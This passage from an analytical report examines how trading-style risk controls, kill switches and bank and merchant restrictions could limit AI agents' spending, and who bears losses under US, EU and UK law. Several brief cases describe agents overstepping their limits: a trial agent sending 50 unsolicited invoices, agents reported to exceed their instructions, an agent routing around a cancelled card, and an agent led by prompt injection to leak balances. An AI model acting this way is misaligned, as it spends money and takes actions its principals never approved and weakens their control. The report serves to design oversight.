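| A total limit that counts orders, not just completed trades | A total limit on everything the agent has spent, ordered or promised |
| Rejection of orders with an unusual price or size | Refusal of purchases far above the usual price or quantity |
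| Rejection of apparent duplicates | A hold on an order that resembles a recent one |
| No trading in restricted securities | A list of permitted sellers and goods |
| Access only for approved people and accounts | Payment details only for approved agents |
| Limits under the broker's exclusive control | Limits that the agent can't change |
| Automatic shutdown after repeated trades | Automatic shutdown after repeated actions |
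| A kill switch for open orders | One command that freezes cards, withdraws orders and cancels access keys |
| Annual review and certification | Regular attempts to exceed each limit, with a named person responsible |

Trading checks can count orders as soon as they enter the market. A spending cap that counted an agent's commitments in the same way would also reserve money for those commitments, such as the studio's $1,080 software contract.

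The SEC's method for dividing a limit would suit agents that use several payment companies. None of these companies can see what the agent spends through the others, so the owner of the design studio could split her $500 limit into $100 at each of five companies. This would keep total spending within $500, but the agent couldn't buy a $310 flight through any one company.

The discount for orders that may never lead to a trade would also help with reservations. Suppose the studio's agent makes ten refundable hotel bookings at $200 each while it waits for a client to confirm a meeting, and expects to keep one. A strict limit would count the full $2,000. A discounted limit might count $400, enough for the booking it expects to keep and one more. But if the agent crashes and cancels none of them, the studio owes $2,000. The SEC's discount is based on a record of how often orders lead to trades,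 and the studio would need a similar record of cancellations.

Checks for duplicates could have stopped some of the wasteful orders by Mona, the Stockholm café's agent. But they could also block legitimate repeat purchases, such as daily orders of fresh milk. Brokers raised a similar objection, and the SEC advised them to consider each customer's trading history. A new agent has no history, so its principal would have to start with strict settings and loosen them later.

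The limit on repetition may be the most useful idea to borrow, because it counts actions instead of money. Pausing the Qwen agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial after ten unsolicited invoices, until a person had looked at them, would have prevented the other 40. RTS 6 similarly limits the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange, although a message costs very little.

RTS 6 also suggests who should be able to override a limit. Before a firm can submit an order that its controls have blocked, its risk department must verify the order and a designated person must approve it. The exception must be temporary and apply to one particular trade. Citigroup's soft blocks, by contrast, let the trader who had made the mistake dismiss the warnings. An agent that can confirm its own unusual purchases has the same weakness. In a small business, the owner may be the only person who can approve exceptions,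 so the approval request should at least show her the total and the reason for the block first.

### A kill switch for an agent

Switching off an agent stops it from making new decisions but doesn't stop what it has already started. A rented server keeps running, an e-mail service may keep sending messages the agent scheduled, and a helper agent with its own card can keep buying things. The principal therefore has to freeze the cards, withdraw orders that sellers haven't accepted, shut down the servers and cancel the access keys.

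To do this quickly, the principal needs a record of what each agent has bought and started, stored where the agent can't change it. RTS 6 requires trading firms to trace each order to an algorithm for the same reason. If the only list of servers is in the agent's working memory, switching off the agent may make the servers harder to find.

The principal should also practise shutting the agent down. Knight's engineers made their loss worse by reversing an update under pressure. A studio owner could make a similar mistake by cancelling the card first, because the agent may treat the declined payments as a technical fault and try another payment method. She can avoid this by stopping the agent first, provided a separate record shows what it has left running. Like a broker's kill switch, even a well-prepared shutdown can withdraw an open order but can't cancel a binding contract.

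### How purchases differ from share orders

A share order lists, in a standard form, the security, the number of shares, the direction of the trade and usually a price. A program can compare it with the latest market price in less than a second. At Citigroup, a missing data feed disabled a check on the basket's total value for a morning, but there is no feed of reference prices for many of the things an agent buys, such as a logo design or an hour of legal advice.

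An exchange also accepts orders only under the identity of a member or a firm with approved access, so the rule can put that firm in charge of the checks. An agent's purchases don't have to go through any one firm, so the principal can have "direct and exclusive control" over the agent's spending only by closing every route that bypasses the checks.

Trading mistakes are also easier to reverse than mistaken purchases, because shares can be resold. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost about 3% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake. A studio that buys the wrong non-refundable flight usually loses the whole price. The money an agent has committed is therefore closer to the likely loss for purchases than for shares, so a total limit on purchases is a better guide to the principal's own losses.

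Most of an agent's purchases can wait a few seconds, so checks that would be too slow for a stock exchange may be practical for shopping. The SEC had to design a rule for markets where programs sent more than 1,000 orders a second. An agent that buys 20 things an hour has time for another program to spend ten seconds examining the seller, the contract and the item.

The largest difference concerns harm to other people. Knight's trades moved prices in dozens of stocks, so some investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, while others benefited. Knight's $460 million loss didn't include this harm, but the harm was related to the size of its orders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A limit based on normal trading volume, such as the 95% limit that Citigroup later added, therefore restricts both the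 firm's losses and the disturbance it can cause.

Size is much less useful for detecting deliberate wrongdoing, even in securities markets. A trader can use small orders to mislead others about demand, so RTS 6 requires separate software to check a firm's orders and trades for market manipulation. This software can take until the next trading day to report a suspicious pattern, because one order may look harmless on its own.

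Many harmful purchases are more like manipulation than like Knight's runaway orders. A check on price, size and duplicates would approve a $30 e-mail subscription that an agent then uses to send forged invoices. To detect the fraud, the principal or the e-mail provider would have to look at what the agent sends.

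## Banks and merchants as gatekeepers, and who bears the loss

No firm has to check an AI agent's purchases the way a broker must check orders, but banks and merchants can refuse them. Several large American banks and merchants did so in the autumn of 2026, soon after Meta launched Muse, an assistant that browses websites, fills in forms and pays for things on a user's behalf.

### The banks' restrictions

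On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, and warned that "there could be thousands" of "rogue agents". ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) adds that JPMorgan uses agents internally, and that Dimon described the bank as neither for nor against them.

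Charles Schwab and Citigroup described similar blocks three days later. The text of a legal update in the National Law Review refers to four outright blocks, but its table shows three. The fourth bank, Wells Fargo, allows outside agents at the customer's risk, under terms that took effect on 24 November.

JPMorgan also declines purchases when a customer has given an agent the number of a Chase card, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a copy of a *Wall Street Journal* report that relies partly on unnamed sources. Agents are already paying with cards from several of its competitors:

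| Institution | Outside agents in customers' accounts | Agents paying with its cards |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Blocked if the agent has the card number |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Not reported |
| Citigroup | Blocked | In use |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked | Not reported |
| Bank of America | Restricted | In use |
| Capital One | Restricted | In use |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's risk | Not reported |

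An agent with a card number can buy things from merchants, but an agent with a bank login may be able to do anything the customer can.

### One password for two users

When a customer logs in, the bank's system receives a username, a password and often a one-time code that the bank has sent to the customer's phone. If the customer gives these to an agent, the system receives the same information when the agent logs in. The code normally protects the customer from a thief who has only the password, but it doesn't stop the agent because the customer has shared it.

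The bank therefore can't give the agent a lower limit than the customer, and its records list the agent's transfers as the customer's own. Banks can look for signs of an agent, such as a login from a data centre or a form completed in a fraction of a second, but these are unreliable because an agent may work inside the customer's own browser. Schwab's chief executive said that the firm blocks agents 10 to 20 times a week, but this count leaves out any that Schwab failed to recognise. Executives at other large banks told the *Journal* that finding and stopping agents that use cards would be difficult to impossible.

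Nobody has publicly shown how often agents misbehave inside accounts. On 22 October, Axios reported that large banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to exceed their instructions and some had contacted bank call centres. Its sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

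A separate login for the agent would solve much of the problem. Banks already offer something similar for people. An older version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* describes tools that let a customer limit a representative, such as a bookkeeper, to certain accounts or tasks. With such a login, the bank could set a limit for the agent, record its actions separately and cancel its access without locking the customer out.

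Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. A signal like this helps a bank only with agents that send it, and a dishonest agent could still log in as the customer.

### What read-only access leaves possible

Banks that block agents still let them see some information. The customer authorises an open-banking provider, such as Plaid, to collect data from the bank and pass it to the agent. The agent can read balances but can't send money or pay a bill. Schwab is building its own connection with the Model Context Protocol, the standard that agents also use to reach the RentAHuman marketplace. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the protocol allows transactions, so it is Schwab's permissions that would make the connection read-only.

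Read-only access prevents an agent from transferring any money, whereas a spending cap only limits the amount. The agent can still find a savings account with a better rate and tell the customer which buttons to press. It can also misuse what it reads. For example, if it can send e-mail, a prompt injection might cause it to reveal the design studio's balances.

### Merchants that refuse agents

Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. Meta had already said that Muse keeps this information in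 secure storage and can't see passwords or payment methods.

Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents, and United Airlines said in November that it would stop personal assistants from booking tickets. Walmart, by contrast, will let customers authorise agents and will distinguish the agents' purchases from the customers' own.

An agent that Amazon has blocked can buy the same printer paper from another shop, but the studio's agent may have no substitute if United is the only airline with a direct morning flight. The agent could ask the owner to book that flight herself, so the refusal would take up a few minutes of her time but might not change where she goes.

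### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon has also tried to keep an agent out through the courts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that its agents were not welcome, and sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer hacking. In March 2026 a judge issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August.

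The appeal depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser on the user's own computer then communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. Writing for the three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that it was therefore the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. He added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

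The decision covers only one element of two anti-hacking laws on one set of facts, so it does not establish a right to shop with an agent. The court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Because the court treated the assistant as the user's tool, the user may be the one breaking those terms.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December the trial judge dismissed part of this complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). If the mobile version relies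 more on Perplexity's own servers, the August reasoning may not protect it. For now, no injunction bars the assistant from Amazon, and neither side has won the case.

### Stripe's one-time cards

Stripe's digital wallet, Link, uses the agent tokens that Visa and Mastercard supply. JPMorgan has been slow to accept them, so Stripe uses another method for Chase cards. Stripe creates a one-time virtual card for the exact price, which the agent uses to pay the shop. Just after the payment goes through, Stripe charges the same amount to the customer's Chase card.

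A Chase customer can let an agent spend on a Chase card, even though JPMorgan blocks agents that have the card's number, because the charge that reaches JPMorgan comes from Stripe. JPMorgan could presumably decline such charges, but unless it could tell which ones came from agents, it would also turn away people who use Link for their own shopping. Link has more than 300 million users.

Merchants pay for this arrangement because the one-time card counts as a commercial card, which usually costs a shop more to accept than a consumer card. If the fee were 1.8% for the customer's own card and 2.7% for the one-time card, an airline selling a $310 ticket would pay $8.37 instead of $5.58. Merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard about the higher fees, and some executives say the one-time cards make returns harder to process.

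The workaround is strong evidence that a single bank's refusal is a weak barrier when another payment company is willing to act as an intermediary. It is weaker evidence about refusals in general, because Stripe depends on the card networks. If Visa and Mastercard sided with the merchants, they could change the fees or forbid the practice for every bank at once. Stripe's method also doesn't help an agent log in to a Chase account and move money.

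### Who pays for a mistake in the United States

Dimon and his finance chief warned that customers may be liable if an agent with their login details does something they didn't want. Consumer payments law mostly supports their view, although it was written with people in mind. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group, concluded after a meeting with banks, merchants, technology companies and consumer advocates that existing protections have "an uncertain application" to agents.

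The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 is the main statute for debit cards and bank transfers. Under the Act, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The customer then loses at most $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days of noticing, and can lose more if she delays. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if she gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If she lends a relative her debit card to withdraw $100 and the relative withdraws $400, she bears the whole loss.

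This could apply in two ways to an agent that was told to pay a $40 bill and paid $400. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, as the appeals court did in the Perplexity case, which would mean she started the transfer herself. Or it could treat the company behind the agent as a person she gave her password to. She would probably lose either way, but her position is much better if she had already told the bank to cut the agent off. If the agent uses her password, the bank can't block it without blocking her too, so she also needs to change the password.

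Credit cards have a similar rule. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. In 1991 a federal appeals court made a company pay for aviation fuel that a pilot had bought with its card, even though the company argued that it had let him use the card only for other flights. Some bank executives plan to tell customers that letting an agent shop with a card is like handing the card to a relative or friend.

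The new bank terms go further than these statutes. Under Chase's updated agreement, which applies from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor agents. The customer summary in the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says only that requests through an AI tool "may be treated" as the customer's own.

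A bank can't use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the 1978 Act. If a thief steals a password from the company that runs the agent and uses it to make a transfer, the transfer is unauthorised whatever the bank's terms say about agents. The terms therefore matter most where the Act is unclear and for business accounts, which it doesn't cover. The design studio is protected only by its contract with the bank and the separate, weaker rules for business transfers.

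Whether the customer authorised a payment is also not the only ground for getting money back:

| What goes wrong for a US consumer | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the card number from the agent's systems | The bank or the merchant, apart from a small amount |
| The agent orders the wrong item from an honest shop | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The agent pays a fake shop by credit card and nothing arrives | The bank or the shop's payment company, if the customer disputes the charge in time |
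| The agent sends a bank transfer to the wrong person | The customer |
| The agent makes a transfer after the customer told the bank to cut it off | The bank |

Some payment executives say they are already seeing AI agents buy from fake shops and make more returns than human shoppers do, but the executives gave no figures.

The company that supplies the agent may absorb some of the losses. Meta offers free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for purchases made through Muse, including for damage, loss and price drops, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. It isn't clear whether the cover extends to purchases the user never asked for.

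### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law gives banks less freedom to refuse access. The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 lets a company with the right licence start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. The bank may deny the company access only for justified reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent payments. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. An agent that logged in with the customer's password would have no right to access under these rules, but a company that obtained a licence for its agent, or worked with a licensed firm, could challenge a blanket refusal like JPMorgan's.

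The same directive makes it harder for an agent to pay alone. For most online payments, the bank must ask the customer for two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and must tie the approval to the exact amount and recipient. Exceptions include small payments and payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted. Where the rule applies, a customer who reads the screen would see that the agent was about to pay $400 instead of $40 before the money moved.

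In the EU and the UK, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear the first €50 (£35 in the UK), or the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank can't prove that a customer authorised a payment merely by showing that someone used the right password. This helps customers more than the American rule does, but like that rule, it may not protect a customer who knowingly gave an agent the means to pay. They may have consented to the payment, or a court may consider the handover grossly negligent.

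Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, usually up to £85,000. The rules are written for cases in which the fraudster deceives a person. If text on a website tricks an AI agent into making the transfer, and the agent's owner never sees the payment, the bank could argue that nobody tricked the customer.

### Caution or self-interest

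The restrictions fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions can limit the power of AI systems from outside. On this reading, the banks are reacting sensibly to software they can't identify, and will loosen the restrictions as controls improve. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the financial software company Embat, calls caution the "necessary first chapter" of adoption. He wants banks to apply the same controls to agents that companies already apply to employees who use company accounts: defined limits, approval by two people and a record of who allowed what.

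A less flattering explanation for blocking agents is that banks are protecting cheap deposits. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, has warned that agents could move money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn an extra $320 to $490 a year, and the bank would lose a deposit on which it paid almost no interest. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that bank shares came under pressure in September after Muse reached the top of the download charts. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money to earn more interest.

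JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid over access to customers' data also supports this explanation. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, it ended with an agreement under which JPMorgan is paid for the data. Since JPMorgan dropped its security objection once it was paid, security was probably not its only concern.

Amazon has a comparable interest in its advertising. Perplexity said the lawsuit was an attempt to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity isn't neutral, but Amazon itself complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. The appeals court also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. Only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

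Self-interest doesn't explain some of the restrictions well, however. An agent that buys shoes with a Chase credit card takes no deposits away from JPMorgan, and the bank normally earns a fee on the purchase. If JPMorgan declines the purchase, it loses revenue to competitors whose cards work. Fear of fraud and disputes better explains the card block, although JPMorgan may also want to stop Stripe from controlling how agents pay. Wells Fargo could also lose deposits, yet it lets agents in and shifts the risk to customers. Read-only access doesn't fit a policy of keeping customers unaware of better rates, either.

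Banks probably have both motives, which lead to different predictions. A bank that mainly fears rogue agents should let agents move money once they have separate logins, low limits and a reliable way to identify themselves, whereas one that mainly fears losing deposits should keep refusing, charge a high price for access or admit only its own agent. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way to connect agents but has given no date for letting them act in accounts.

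US regulators could settle part of this. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have made banks share customers' data with authorised companies for free, but a court blocked its enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal for government review in August 2026. It still has to decide whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. Banks now pay staff to keep agents out, but they could earn money from agents' access if the final rule allows fees.
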